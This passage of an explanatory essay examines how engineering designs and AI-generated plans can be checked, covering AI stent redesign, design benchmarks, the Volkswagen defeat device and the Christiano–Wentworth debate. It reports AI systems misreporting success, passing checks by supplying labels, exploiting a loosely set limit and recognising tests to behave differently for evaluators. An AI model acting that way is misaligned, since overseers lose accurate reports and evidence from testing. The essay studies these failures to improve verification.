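Replacing the simulator with a physical test removes some of these errors but can introduce others. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, evolved a circuit to distinguish a low tone from a high one, scoring every candidate on a real, reprogrammable chip. The final circuit worked perfectly without a clock and used fewer than 40 of the 100 available cells. A few of those cells had no connection to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson disabled them. It also performed worse on a different part of the same chip and outside a narrow range of temperatures. The circuit depended on physical peculiarities of one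 patch of silicon, and ordinary design rules would have prevented this. Thompson later scored candidates on several chips at different temperatures, and the resulting circuits worked in a much wider range of conditions.

### A stent redesigned by GPT-6 Astra

In November 2026, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues reported in *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* that they had given OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a magnesium stent to redesign. The stent's struts form zigzags, which a balloon opens out inside the blood vessel. Magnesium dissolves in the body over time, but it stretches less before breaking than the metals in permanent stents, so the aim was to reduce the strain in the bends of the zigzags. Within small tolerances, the new design had to hold the vessel at least as open as the original did, shorten no more as it expanded, and use no more metal.

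GPT-6 Astra could change about 1,650 values, from the width of the struts to small bumps on the edges of each of the 60 bends. It was allowed 15 simulations of about two hours each, including one of the original design. After each round it received the full results and analysed them with programs it wrote. Each design's score was the strain that only the worst tenth of its bends exceeded. The score fell 32%, from 0.1604 to 0.1085, and the AI calls cost $19. Three-quarters of the gain came from the first three designs, which GPT-6 Astra proposed after seeing only the original's results.

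Every design gets a new mesh, so even nearly identical designs score slightly differently. The researchers rebuilt four of the best designs with struts a thousandth of a millimetre thinner, and all four scored worse, by 0.0008 to 0.0031. The optimiser's curse would produce this result, although by chance alone all four would score worse one time in 16. The improvement of 0.052 is far larger than these differences.

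A colleague at the same research centre then ran an earlier GPT-6 Astra design, which had scored 25% better than the original, through a separate, more detailed model that GPT-6 Astra had never seen. This model also simulates squeezing the stent onto the balloon, tracks damage in the metal, and takes 17 to 39 hours per design.

| Result in the separate model | Compared with the original design |
|---|---|
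| Strain exceeded only by the worst tenth of the bends | 14% lower |
| Strain in the worst bend | 24% lower |
| Damage at the worst spot, fully expanded | 63% lower |
| Share of the metal in which tiny holes start to merge | 8.6%, up from 7.0% |
| Force needed to squeeze the stent onto the balloon | About 16% higher |

The improvement was therefore real, but strain fell by 14% instead of 25%, and two results not included in the score got worse. The two models use different magnesium alloys, so the gap does not measure the first model's error alone. The study did not run the design with the 32% improvement through the second model, and it did not include a physical stent.

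That design's inner diameter is also only 0.003 mm above the minimum, and a new mesh typically changes the calculated diameter by 0.005 mm. GPT-6 Astra mentioned the small margin in its final report and added that the simulations did not validate the stent for fracture, fatigue or clinical use.

### Better scores without better stents

The researchers also ran Tosca, a commercial optimiser that reshapes the surface of a mesh to reduce the highest stress. Tosca started from the original stent and used the same 15 simulations, and its best valid design reduced the strain score by 10%. Its target, the peak stress on the surfaces it could move, continued to fall, ending 39% below its starting value, while strain built up in adjacent fixed patches that the target did not cover. The highest strain reached 0.47, but the measurements behind the material model end at 0.18. Beyond that point the model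 holds the stress constant, so a target based on stress could not detect the further rise in strain.

The comparison was not quite even, because only GPT-6 Astra could read the score and all the limits directly. Starostina and colleagues accept that an expert might get better results from Tosca with other settings. Starting from a simple redesign by GPT-6 Astra, Tosca improved the score by a further 12%, measured on fresh meshes.

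The limit on shortening was first set as a percentage of the stent's length, so lengthening the stent made the limit easier to meet. Two of three early answers from GPT-6 Astra did this. The original stent is 38.7 mm long and shortens by 1.33 mm, or 3.4%. For a 41 mm stent, the same 1.33 mm would be 3.2%, with no benefit to the patient. The researchers therefore set the limit in millimetres instead.

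In another trial, GPT-6 Astra received only the numbers, with every mention of the physics removed. It moved a link away from a bend near one of the three points that hold the simulated stent in place. Those points artificially strain the nearby bends. The change avoided this quirk of the simulation but did not lower the strain score, and the stent shortened by 66% more.

People had written the stent's simulation. To test whether AI models could do this too, the researchers asked six models to set up a simulation of a metal bar whose best shape is known. Five succeeded in most of their sessions. The weakest, Qwen 3.5, succeeded in one of its nine sessions. In three others, it reported success with a simulation that ran but measured the wrong thing. In one the metal could not bend permanently, in another the pulling force was zero, and in the third there was no strain.

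Such mistakes are hard to catch automatically. In *MechFoundry* (Luo, Conte and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 chose the loads, supports and materials for 50 objects, such as a hammer and a park bench, from brief descriptions. The calculations were straightforward to check. Conventional finite-element models typically gave movements within 5 to 7% of the original results, or about 3% with finer cells. But no program could check whether the loads and supports were sensible. Two panels of AI reviewers graded those choices, with only slight to fair agreement.

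### What the benchmarks score

Three benchmarks from 2026 set AI systems many design or modelling tasks and graded the results with programs that the AI could not alter. *PhysDesignBench* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) has 26 tasks, mostly in optics, such as designing a chip that separates colours of light. In *Vibe Building* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), AI systems chose the structure of buildings under the codes of several countries. In *SimuVerity* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), they had to build 101 models of batteries, aircraft and other systems in the simulation program Simulink.

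| Study and AI system | Basic check | Full requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Momeni and colleagues: GPT-6 Astra | 16 of 16 open-ended designs were valid | 2 of 16 reached their performance targets |
| Jiang and colleagues: their own system, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 91% passed the checks available during design | 36% also passed new earthquake and wind simulations and a rule on beam proportions |
| Zhang and colleagues: Claude Opus 4.8 | 86% of models ran | Average score of 43 out of 100, against 96 for the reference models |

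The first result may understate what the AI could do, because it had only about two hours per task. The experts who wrote the open-ended tasks had to show that a valid design was possible, but not that a valid design could reach the targets. Newer models have since overtaken those that Zhang and colleagues tested in the third study.

In the building study, designs most often failed the rule on beam proportions, which only 46% met. The system had not checked this rule while designing. When the researchers added the check, the share of designs that passed every rule rose from 36% to 45%. They also had a language model, instead of the physics program, decide when a design was good enough. The model was given the design and the building code's limits but no simulation results, and 58% of the designs it accepted broke the code. With a stronger model, the figure was 57%.

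Structural similarity to the reference model was also a poor guide to a model's score. Of the 39 Simulink models from one run that experts judged closest in structure to the reference, seven scored zero.

An AI can make a design pass every check without improving the object. Son, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback*, gave the older GPT-5.5 up to ten attempts at each of 50 engineering parts and assemblies. The model met all the requirements for nine of them. In three of those nine, the structure was already mostly sound, and the model passed by supplying labels or mass data that the checking program needed.

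Scores can be much higher on other tasks. In *Beyond Executable Models* (Wang, 2026), the best set-ups passed 202 of 232 tasks that involved writing, repairing or tuning models in the Modelica language.

### A jet engine in four weeks

None of these scores involved a physical object. In spring 2026, 31 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology formed seven teams to design, build and test a small jet engine in four weeks, with almost unlimited use of AI models. The engine was meant to produce 50 to 100 pounds of thrust and complete five 60-second runs. MIT AeroAstro's *Can AI build a jet engine?* reports that two teams reached a full engine test.

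One of the finalists, Fast and Fractured, had relied heavily on AI to compare designs, and none of its members had worked on gas turbines before. The team was the only finalist whose small test combustor lit at the first attempt. In the full test, however, its engine's rotor rubbed against the housing and seized. The winning team, 811 Crew, had resisted using AI, and its engine started and produced net thrust.

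Two engines are too few to judge AI, particularly as the winners also knew more about turbines at the start. MIT AeroAstro does not say whether the design, the manufacture or the assembly made the rotor rub. But the result shows that a successful test of one component was not enough to predict how the whole engine would behave. Professor Zolti Spakovszky, one of the organisers, said that manufacturing, not design or analysis, had limited the teams' speed.

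### A car that recognised its test

A designer who knows how a test works can cheat deliberately, whereas the searches that produced floating solar panels exploited a fault unintentionally. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests from signs such as the car's speed and the position of the steering wheel. The software turned the emissions controls fully on during a test and reduced their effect in normal driving, when the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

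Researchers at West Virginia University used portable instruments to measure emissions from cars driven on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both met the limit in the laboratory. More laboratory tests would not have revealed this, because the cars would have passed every one. Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems, but in 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States.

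If a search has accidentally exploited a fault in one check, a second check without that fault will probably reveal it. If instead the designer or the product can recognise tests, a long run of passes is weak evidence unless some of the tests look like ordinary use. The designer of a steel bracket could make it strong only where the expected test will load it, even though the bracket itself cannot behave differently in a laboratory.

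The International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, found that AI models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations. Knowing about a test is harmless if the test measures what people want. In a small task by Starostina and colleagues, AI agents designed the shape of a hole in a plate, knowing that the result would be judged using a finer mesh. One agent allowed for this in its design, as a good engineer would.

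### Checks that the designer has not seen

The easiest precaution is to rebuild the winning design with a finer mesh, as in an ordinary refinement study. Tosca's best design for the plate had a peak stress of 95.5 newtons per square millimetre on its own mesh and 109.4 on a finer one. The optimiser had produced a sharp step in the edge of the hole that the coarse mesh could not resolve.

Engineers should also measure things that were not part of the score, such as the force needed to squeeze the stent onto its balloon. They should withhold the results from the designer until the design is final, because any result that goes back to the designer becomes part of the search. Even choosing between finalists can bring the bias back. If engineers score ten equally good finalists again, each with a new random error of 5%, and pick the leader, its new score will be about 8% too high on average. They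 must then score the chosen design once more and rely on that figure.

A second model is most useful if its assumptions differ from the first model's, and it needs its own evidence of credibility. The new earthquake and wind simulations in the building study used the same physical model as the design process, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, so the simulations could not reveal an error in that model. The second stent model added new physics, but it needed 63 hours of processor time for one GPT-6 Astra design, twice as much as all 15 simulations in the main search combined.

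Testing physical samples can reveal errors that every available model shares. Thompson's circuit is a reason to test several copies, from different batches and under different conditions. If the product contains software, engineers should get some samples from customers and test them in ordinary use. The European Union began requiring on-road emissions tests for new types of car in September 2017.

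## The conditions that make a design checkable

Precautions against a false pass, such as withheld measurements and road tests, work only if someone knows what to measure. AI safety researchers disagree about how often people can judge work they could not have produced themselves. Engineers' experience supports each side on some points and suggests which conditions make such judgements reliable.

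### Is checking easier than producing?

The dispute began with *alignment* research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist, had argued that people could not check an AI system's contributions to this research. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, disagreed, writing in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that checking is "much, much easier" than producing in virtually every field of research and development.

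In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022), Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, gives examples of things that are easier to judge than to do. Spectators can see who is winning a match they could not play in, and buyers can compare smartphones they could not build. A paper for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and 12 to review, yet two committees agree on whether to accept it 77% of the time. Much of that agreement could be chance, since two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²).

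Leike also lists exceptions, such as nutritional supplements. Few buyers have the equipment to test them, and many supplements lack the promised benefits or contain contaminants. In a later talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023), he was unsure whether anyone has a good way to identify good economic policy.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replies that such examples come from fields where checking is already easy. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he considers ordinary possessions such as a keyboard, a desk and a refrigerator, and expects that a close study of almost any of them would reveal flaws the owner would gladly have paid to avoid. Buyers don't notice these flaws, so manufacturers gain little by fixing them.

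### A test with a cardboard hose

Christiano and Wentworth had already argued over one such product, the portable air conditioner. The cheaper kind has a single hose. As Thompson (2007) explains in *Two-Hose Units in Residential Applications*, it cools its hot parts with room air and blows that air outdoors. Warm air then leaks into the room to replace it. A two-hose model draws the cooling air from outdoors instead. Wentworth thought that buyers who understood the difference would happily pay about $20 more for a second hose on a machine costing $300 to $500.

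In *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion*, Wentworth (2022) reports fitting a cardboard second hose to his own air conditioner. He had announced in advance that he would measure how much cooler the room was than the air outside. He predicted that the second hose would increase this difference by at least 50%, and Christiano estimated 33 to 43%. The actual increase was 10% with the fan on low and 19% on high.

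A run with the machine switched off showed why both were wrong. The room stayed 7.3°C cooler than the outside air, so the agreed measure mostly reflected the building. Wentworth then used the room's temperature in that run as the baseline. On the high setting, two hoses had cooled the room by 2.8°C, twice the 1.4°C with one hose. He warned readers to be suspicious of this analysis because he had not planned it. The ratio also depends on the baseline. Subtracting 7.3°C from each of the original indoor-outdoor differences gives 5.0°C and 3.1°C, a ratio of only 1.6.

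One commenter objected that the machine had done its job because it made the room comfortable with a single hose. Whether the missing second hose is a flaw depends on whether the requirement is a comfortable room or efficient cooling. The experiment was far easier than designing an air conditioner, as Christiano would expect, but it still wasn't easy. Without the extra run, everyone would have drawn the wrong conclusion from a careful measurement.

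### Easier does not mean safe

Another reply to Wentworth is that he argues against the claim that checking is easy, while Christiano claims only that it is easier than producing. A check can be much quicker than producing a design and still miss too many dangerous flaws. Suppose each design takes 1,000 hours to produce and one in 20 has a dangerous flaw. A ten-hour check that finds 90% of those flaws takes a hundredth of the time, but about one approved design in 190 is still dangerous. That rate might be acceptable for shelf brackets, but not for airliners.

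Wentworth answers that if people's survival depends on even one property of an AI system that they cannot check, such as whether it is deceiving them, they cannot safely delegate the work of making it safe, however easily they can check everything else.

Some commenters also reject Wentworth's account of Christiano, saying that Christiano does not think checking is generally easy. His recent statements support them. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligent AI. It is consistent to believe that checking is much easier than producing but may still not be good enough.

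### Ten conditions

The engineering cases suggest ten conditions that help people judge a design before they depend on it.

| Condition | What it contributes | A case where it was missing or weak |
|---|---|---|
| A stated requirement | Every other check needs something to compare the design with | An early limit on the stent's shortening was a percentage, so making the stent longer helped to meet it |
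| Known laws and measured properties | Engineers can predict how an object will behave before it exists | Nobody calculated how wind would twist the deck at Tacoma Narrows |
| Parts that engineers can check separately | Tests are cheap to repeat, and faults are easier to trace | A student jet engine seized although its combustor had worked in a separate test |
| A bounded operating envelope | The checks have to cover only a limited range of conditions | Engineers applied the Crater equation to foam 400 times larger than any projectile they had tested |
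| Affordable margin | Ordinary variation and small errors do no harm | Much thicker walls would have kept Sleipner's base from floating properly |
| Representative tests whose failure is tolerable | Engineers can discover failure modes that nobody predicted | An earlier overload had made the Comet's test fuselage last longer than the real aircraft |
| Observability | People can find damage or errors in time to act | Corrosion spread unseen between the bonded sheets of the Aloha 737 |
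| Many similar copies and a service record | Rare and slow failures occur often enough for engineers to count and correct them | Only 14 Concordes entered service, too few to measure their reliability before one crashed |
| An independent checker | Someone questions the designer's assumptions and can stop the work | Titan's operator declined an outside review |
| A designer who is not trying to pass falsely | Good behaviour in a test is evidence of good behaviour in use | Volkswagen's cars recognised emissions tests |

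Engineers create many of these conditions themselves. Chip designers, for example, add scan chains and follow design rules. A checker can also refuse any design that is too hard to judge. Nobody has a general method for deciding whether any program will eventually stop, but someone who needs a program that stops can reject any that they can't show will stop, and ask for a simpler version. As a result, some good designs never get built.

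### Which conditions can replace one another

Few designs meet all ten conditions, but meeting some can, within limits, make up for missing several of the others. A large bridge has few close copies and engineers can't load it until it breaks, but they know its materials well and can usually include a safety margin.

*Margin can make up for inaccuracy.* The part described earlier had an average strength of 70, an average load of 40 and a reliability index of 3.84. If the load's standard deviation is 10 instead of 5, engineers can restore the index by raising the average strength to 40 + 3.84 × √(6² + 10²) ≈ 85, which makes the part about a fifth stronger. But a margin against one failure mode may not protect against others.

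A designer can partly make up for not knowing the conditions of use by setting stricter limits. The shelf bracket might come off a crumbling plaster wall under 12 kg of books. A seller who knows nothing about the customer's wall could set a limit of 6 kg, which leaves a safety factor of 2 even in that plaster. The lower limit makes the bracket less useful, and it doesn't protect customers who ignore it or have a much weaker wall.

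Engineers don't need to predict when a crack will start if inspectors can find it before it becomes dangerous. In the earlier example, three inspections that each found 90% of cracks missed one crack in 1,000. If each inspection finds only 70%, six inspections in the same period miss slightly fewer (0.3⁶ ≈ 0.0007), provided the misses are independent. Adding inspections does not help if inspectors cannot see the crack at all.

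Service experience can replace some theory. The American load factors of 1980 reproduced the safety of structures that had served well, although nobody knew exactly how safe those structures were. Theory can also replace some experience, as when engineers applied what they had learned about fatigue from the Comet to aircraft of other shapes. Both become unreliable when applied far from the conditions they came from, as the American shear rule of 1963 did for very thick slabs.

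A measurement can serve as a second opinion on a design. The sag measured in the Hartford arena's roof was clearer evidence against the designers' model than many reviewers would have provided, but the roof still collapsed because nobody with the power to close the arena acted on it.

### What has no substitute

Margin and testing cannot replace the requirement. If the requirement leaves out something important, further checks will only confirm more precisely that the design meets an incomplete requirement.

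Checking a design also requires some measurement taken under conditions close to its use, which a second reviewer or a finer simulation mesh cannot supply. The measurement can come from tests of the object, from similar objects in service, or from small samples, if a theory reliably connects their behavior to that of the whole object.

Honesty is hard to replace, as the Volkswagen case suggests. Here is an invented example. Most designs are sound and pass every test, some have an accidental fault that makes them fail one test in ten, and a few recognise tests and always pass:

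| | Share before testing | Share among designs that pass 50 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 90% | 98.9% |
| Accidental fault | 9% | 0.05% |
| Recognises tests | 1% | 1.1% |

The tests remove nearly all the accidental faults but none of the deception. Another 5,000 passes would leave the last figure at 1.1%. Only a different kind of evidence can lower it, such as a test that the design cannot distinguish from ordinary use or an inspection of how it works inside. Christiano warned in a November 2026 lecture that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to suit the evaluator (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

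Deception can make work harder to check than to produce, as Leike acknowledges. Reviewers who suspect that a program contains a hidden trap cannot safely run it to find out. They have to read the code instead, and it might be easier to write the program again themselves.

### What engineering says about the dispute

Christiano and Leike have a strong case when somebody has already pointed out a possible flaw. Leike observes that a programmer can confirm a reported bug much more easily than find it. Likewise, a few lines of arithmetic would have confirmed Sleipner's missing shear force or the doubled load in the Hyatt walkways, and doing that arithmetic does not require the skill to design a gas platform or a hotel.

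Checking a whole design takes much more time. Chip makers spend about half of a project's time on it, and more than five years passed between the first flight of the 737 MAX 10 and its certification. Checking may still be easier than producing in these fields, but not by as large a factor as the examples of a football match or a smartphone suggest.

Wentworth's argument is stronger when nobody knows where to look for a flaw. Sleipner's software checked thousands of places but left the one that failed off the list for hand checks. In Walker's survey, far more structural failures came from a poor understanding of loads or behaviour than from serious mistakes in calculations and drawings. The 737 MAX also fits Wentworth's argument about a single vital property, because the safety of MCAS depended on an assumption about pilots that its checkers had not properly tested.

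His examples of household goods are weaker evidence, because they mostly show what happens when buyers have to do the checking alone. Airline passengers are no better at judging wings than refrigerators, but they fly safely because authorities and investigators check aircraft for them. Leike similarly says that supplements are often poor because few regulations make up for what buyers cannot see. A public checker can still choose a bad measure. Wentworth complains that the official American energy rating makes single-hose air conditioners look much better than they are.

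The two sides also differ over learning from failure. Christiano says people usually solve technical problems by trying things and fixing what goes wrong, but he worries that AI products could be valuable without being aligned, so failures might not force anyone to solve alignment in time. Wentworth thinks repeated attempts help only with problems that people notice. Aviation's record supports Christiano's general description, but noticing the problems took an elaborate system of reports and investigations. Even that was sometimes not enough, as when Concorde's tyres burst dozens of times before the 2000 crash.

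Neither side can treat the overall success of engineering as a fair sample. Engineers tend to build what they know how to check, and modern airliners are safe largely because of corrections made after people died. Because undiscovered flaws are missing from the record, Christiano cannot assume they are rare, but Wentworth cannot count them either. Few cases involve a designer who was both dishonest and much more capable than the checkers.

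Leike describes an experiment that could provide better evidence. Researchers take real pieces of work, plant a subtle flaw in some of them, and show each evaluator either the original or the altered version at random. They then count how many flaws people find with and without help. Chip engineers do something similar when they simulate one fault at a time to measure how well their tests catch faults. The result depends on which flaws the researchers plant. Evaluators might notice signs of tampering instead of the flaw itself, and researchers can't plant kinds of flaws that nobody has thought of.

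## Applying the conditions to AI-generated plans outside engineering

For each of the ten conditions, a checker asks whether the plan meets it, whether someone could change the plan to meet it, and how long that would take. Most of the answers are the same whether a person or an AI system wrote the plan. The table covers three plans an AI system might propose: a new protein drug, a 20-year expansion of a national power grid, and a national reform of schools or pensions.

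| Condition | Protein drug | Grid expansion | School or pension reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated requirement | Clear at each stage | Clear for voltage and supply | People disagree about the aim |
| Known laws and properties | Weak predictions | Strong for equipment, weak for its users | Strong for ages and arithmetic, weak for behaviour |
| Separate parts | Binding, but not effects on the whole body | Lines and transformers, but not their interactions | Few |
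| Operating envelope | Set doses and patient groups | Set voltages, but changing equipment | Almost everyone, for decades |
| Affordable margin | A low dose, for some drugs | Yes, at a price | Money, but not lost school years |
| Tolerable tests | Cheap in the laboratory, slow in patients | Simulations and single devices | Trials in some districts |
| Observability | Good in the laboratory, partial in patients | Good on main lines, poor behind them | Late and indirect |
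| Copies and record | Many identical doses | One grid with many similar parts | One country |
| Independent checker | Medicines regulator | Energy regulator, if it has the expertise | Auditors and researchers, with little power to stop it |
| No false passes | Hard to fake binding in an outside laboratory | Companies may deliver less than they promise | Schools and officials may work towards the measure |

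### A protein drug

Many protein drugs work by binding to a particular molecule in the body and blocking it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, reports evidence that designed proteins bound to five targets. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the details. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins, and specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose the candidates. OpenAI's partner Onava tested 322 candidates, and 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets.

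An 11% success rate would be unacceptable for bridges, but a failed protein costs little and hurts nobody. If each design has an 11% chance of binding, a batch of 20 has about a 90% chance of containing at least one that binds (1 − 0.89²⁰). But results varied widely between targets. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese news item, lists 18 successes for one target and only one for the hardest. If each target had about 64 designs, a batch of 20 for the hardest target would have only a 27% chance of containing a success.

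The models did much better when they started from something that already worked. In a second experiment, they redesigned the binding loops of six small antibody fragments, and 128 of the 182 new sequences bound. Airliner manufacturers similarly benefit from making small changes to proven designs.

Laboratory tests matter because computer scores are a poor substitute for them. OpenAI's newest internal model succeeded on 43.7% of one set of simulated design tasks, against 27.8% for RFdiffusion, a specialised model. But nobody has yet confirmed that result in a laboratory, and RFdiffusion's original paper reported that only 19% of its designs bound their targets in laboratory tests, though not all the targets were the same as in the simulated tasks. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, about an earlier protein model, calls such computer evaluations "often of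 limited value".

Binding is also only the first requirement. As oaoage points out, researchers still have to test whether a protein binds only to its target, stays stable, has the intended biological effect and is safe. The last tests must be done in patients, and a final-stage trial commonly takes one to four years. Faster design shortens this stage very little, because the disease still progresses at the same rate. Even a large trial can miss a rare side effect. If one patient in 5,000 has a severe reaction, a trial of 3,000 people has a 55% chance of seeing no case. Doctors must therefore keep reporting problems after approval.

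An AI-designed drug can be checked about as well as any other drug. Nobody has to trust the designer's predictions, because cheap tests remove most failures before anyone takes the drug. These checks are good enough to justify starting on such a plan, but they can't show early on that it will produce a medicine.

### The expansion of a power grid

Engineers can simulate currents and voltages far better than they can predict how a protein behaves, but the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal still collapsed on 28 April 2025, and more than 50 million people lost power. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it the first European blackout caused by excessive voltage.

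In *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, Bialek (2026) explains the physics for non-specialists. In a grid that uses alternating current, some energy flows back and forth without doing useful work. Engineers call this *reactive power*. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that produces it raises the voltage. Lightly loaded power lines produce more reactive power than they absorb.

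Shortly after noon, power began to swing across the Iberian grid. Operators reconnected ten lines and reduced exports, which stopped the swings but raised the voltage. From 12:32, large solar and wind plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts. Spanish rules made these plants absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, so they now absorbed less. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, use a typical proportion of 0.203, which puts the loss at about 100 megavars (500 × 0.203). At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected because of high voltage, which removed another 165 megavars of absorption. The voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. The whole system was down 27 seconds after the transformer disconnected.

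Investigators found several causes that a model of the lines and power stations could easily leave out:

- *Equipment settings.* The main line at Granada was at 417.9 kilovolts, well below Spain's limit of 435. But protective devices measure the voltage inside a plant, where it can be higher, and ENTSO-E found that many of their settings broke the rules or did not suit the grid.
- *Incentives.* Several conventional power stations reached the required level of reactive power less than 75% of the time, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. They paid no penalty for this.
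- *People.* Only about 58% of the capacity of Spain's shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, was connected. Staff had to switch on the rest by hand and had no time to do so.
- *Markets.* When the price of electricity fell below zero, many solar and wind plants cut their output together.
- *Unseen equipment.* Small rooftop solar systems also switched off, and grid operators could neither monitor nor control most of them.
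- *Late changes.* One of two power stations chosen to steady the voltage in the south-west dropped out the night before, and the grid operator did not replace it.

The account of the late change comes from EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026). Two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the review. The regulator has since opened investigations into the grid operator and the large generating companies. EPRI also describes a warning six days earlier, when the voltage in the south-west passed 435 kilovolts after rising by about 20 kilovolts in under two minutes.

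The automatic defences worked as designed, but their designers had mainly prepared for a shortage of power. The defences disconnected customers, which raised the voltage further, though the blackout would have happened anyway.

The equations themselves worked well. Once the panel had collected the missing facts, its simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the collapse, but that more *inertia*, the steadying effect of heavy rotating generators, would not have kept the Spanish and Portuguese grids synchronized with the rest of Europe. The panel published these findings almost 11 months after the blackout, whereas a planner needs them beforehand.

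Albustami and Taha have developed a way to find some of these dangers in advance. Standard checks calculate the steady state after a fault, whereas their method calculates the voltage at each protective device during the seconds in which the device might trip. It also reports when the data are too poor to call a plant safe. In simulations, including one of an artificial grid with 2,000 connection points, no plant that the method declared safe tripped during those seconds. Operators would still have to collect the settings.

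A checker could approve a single new power line largely by calculation, but not a whole 20-year grid expansion. Bialek warns that the software controlling devices in solar and wind plants increasingly determines how grids behave, and that engineers do not yet understand how thousands of these devices interact. Experts can also be too pessimistic. Around 2010 they agreed that wind and solar could not safely supply more than 20 to 25% of a grid's power, but the limit in Ireland is now 80%. Planners therefore have good reason to build in stages and measure the grid's behaviour after each one.

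### A national reform

Some parts of a pension plan are easy to check. Everyone who will retire in the next 40 years is already alive, so forecasters can estimate the number of pensioners fairly well. The harder question is what people will do. Suppose that each pension equals half a wage and that 100 workers support 50 pensioners. A reform raises the pension age, which is meant to turn eight of the pensioners into workers:

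| | Workers | People receiving benefits | Contribution needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reform | 100 | 50 | 25.0% of wages |
| All eight work | 108 | 42 | 19.4% |
| Four work, and four move to a disability benefit of equal value | 104 | 46 | 22.1% |

The arithmetic is correct in every row, but about half of the saving disappears in the last row. A laboratory can measure the strength of steel, but not how many people will keep working. That number may depend on the job market, health and what the government announces. Some people may retire early to escape the new rules, which would change the numbers before the reform starts.

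School reforms have the same difficulty. Kenya's contract-teacher programme raised test scores when a charity ran it but not when the government did. If a ministry rewards schools for high scores, teachers can also drill pupils for the test without improving their education much. That is a milder version of what Volkswagen did, and it can happen even if whoever wrote the plan was honest.

A country has only one national school system, but it can create something like copies by starting a reform in some districts before others. Suppose districts' average scores normally vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. If one district adopts the reform and another does not, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 14 points, so a real gain of 5 could not be distinguished from normal variation. With 50 randomly chosen districts in each group, the standard error falls to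 2 (10 × √(1/50 + 1/50)), and a gain of 5 would probably be detectable.

A district trial still misses effects that appear only at full scale. One district can hire good teachers from its neighbours, but a whole country can't. A national plan can also provoke organised opposition, as one did in Kenya from the teachers' union. Results come late. A child who starts school at six will not be an adult worker for more than ten years, and a pension reform may take 40 years to affect someone's whole career. Other countries' reforms provide some evidence, but countries differ at least as much as nuclear reactors do.

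People may also disagree about what a plan is required to achieve. One voter may want pensions to prevent poverty, and another may want them to reflect what each person paid in. A model can estimate how well a reform would meet each aim, but citizens or their representatives have to decide how much each aim matters.

A government could approve a first stage of such a reform that it can stop, then decide on the next stage when it has the results. A favorable forecast from an AI system would not alone justify approving the whole reform at once.

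### What can make a plan easier to check, and at what price

Planners can choose *known components*, such as an antibody that already binds or a type of transformer with a long service record, though they may reject something better by doing so. They can also add *instruments*. pv magazine reports that the Iberian operators had no live display of the gap between the reactive power they needed and what power stations supplied. Measuring that gap would cost little compared with a blackout, but someone would still have to act on the reading.

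*Reserves* are more expensive. *The (Hopefully) Enlightening Blackout in Spain* (Batlle, Barruso and colleagues, 2025) reports that Spain spent €328 million on voltage control in April 2025 and €460 million in May, after the blackout. If that €132 million increase continued every month, it would come to about €1.6 billion a year. The paper's high estimate of the blackout's cost is just under €3.5 billion, so the extra spending would pay for itself only if it prevented such a blackout about every two years. Permanent equipment may be cheaper. The government announced €750 million for new equipment and improvements to substations, and Spain's regulator had already calculated that reactors in one area would cost about an eighth of what the grid operator was paying power stations. But planners need to know which kind of reserve to buy, since more inertia would not have prevented the blackout.

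*Reversible stages* delay the benefits of a good plan. If half the country waits three years for a good reform, the country loses half the benefits it would have had in those years. Some stages are also harder to reverse than others. A ministry can end a teacher's contract, but it can't give pupils back a wasted year.

Under a *stop rule*, planners decide in advance which result would end the plan. Suppose a government will stop a school reform if scores in the first districts to adopt it are lower than in the others. With 50 districts in each group, a reform that adds 4 points has about a 2% chance of being stopped by mistake. With 10 in each group, the chance is 19%. The government should choose the rule before the trial, because people who have spent years on a reform can usually find a reason to continue.

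An *outside reviewer* needs expertise as well as independence. Spain's grid operator draws up the plan for new lines and earns a regulated return on what it builds. Batlle and colleagues write that ministries and regulators fall far short of the technical capacity needed to evaluate such plans. They also say that planners have traditionally paid little attention to technical security compared with cost and capacity. They would prefer to separate grid ownership from grid operation or, failing that, to set up an expert planning office with no financial interest in the result.

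More money would pay for more district trials and better instruments, but it would not give a government the results of a 40-year reform this year, an identical country to test it on, or agreement about what pensions are for. It also could not guarantee that a very capable designer is honest. Honesty matters less when an outside laboratory can test whether a protein binds. The designer of a reform, however, may know better than the reviewers which assumptions they will fail to question.

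### AI systems built around checks

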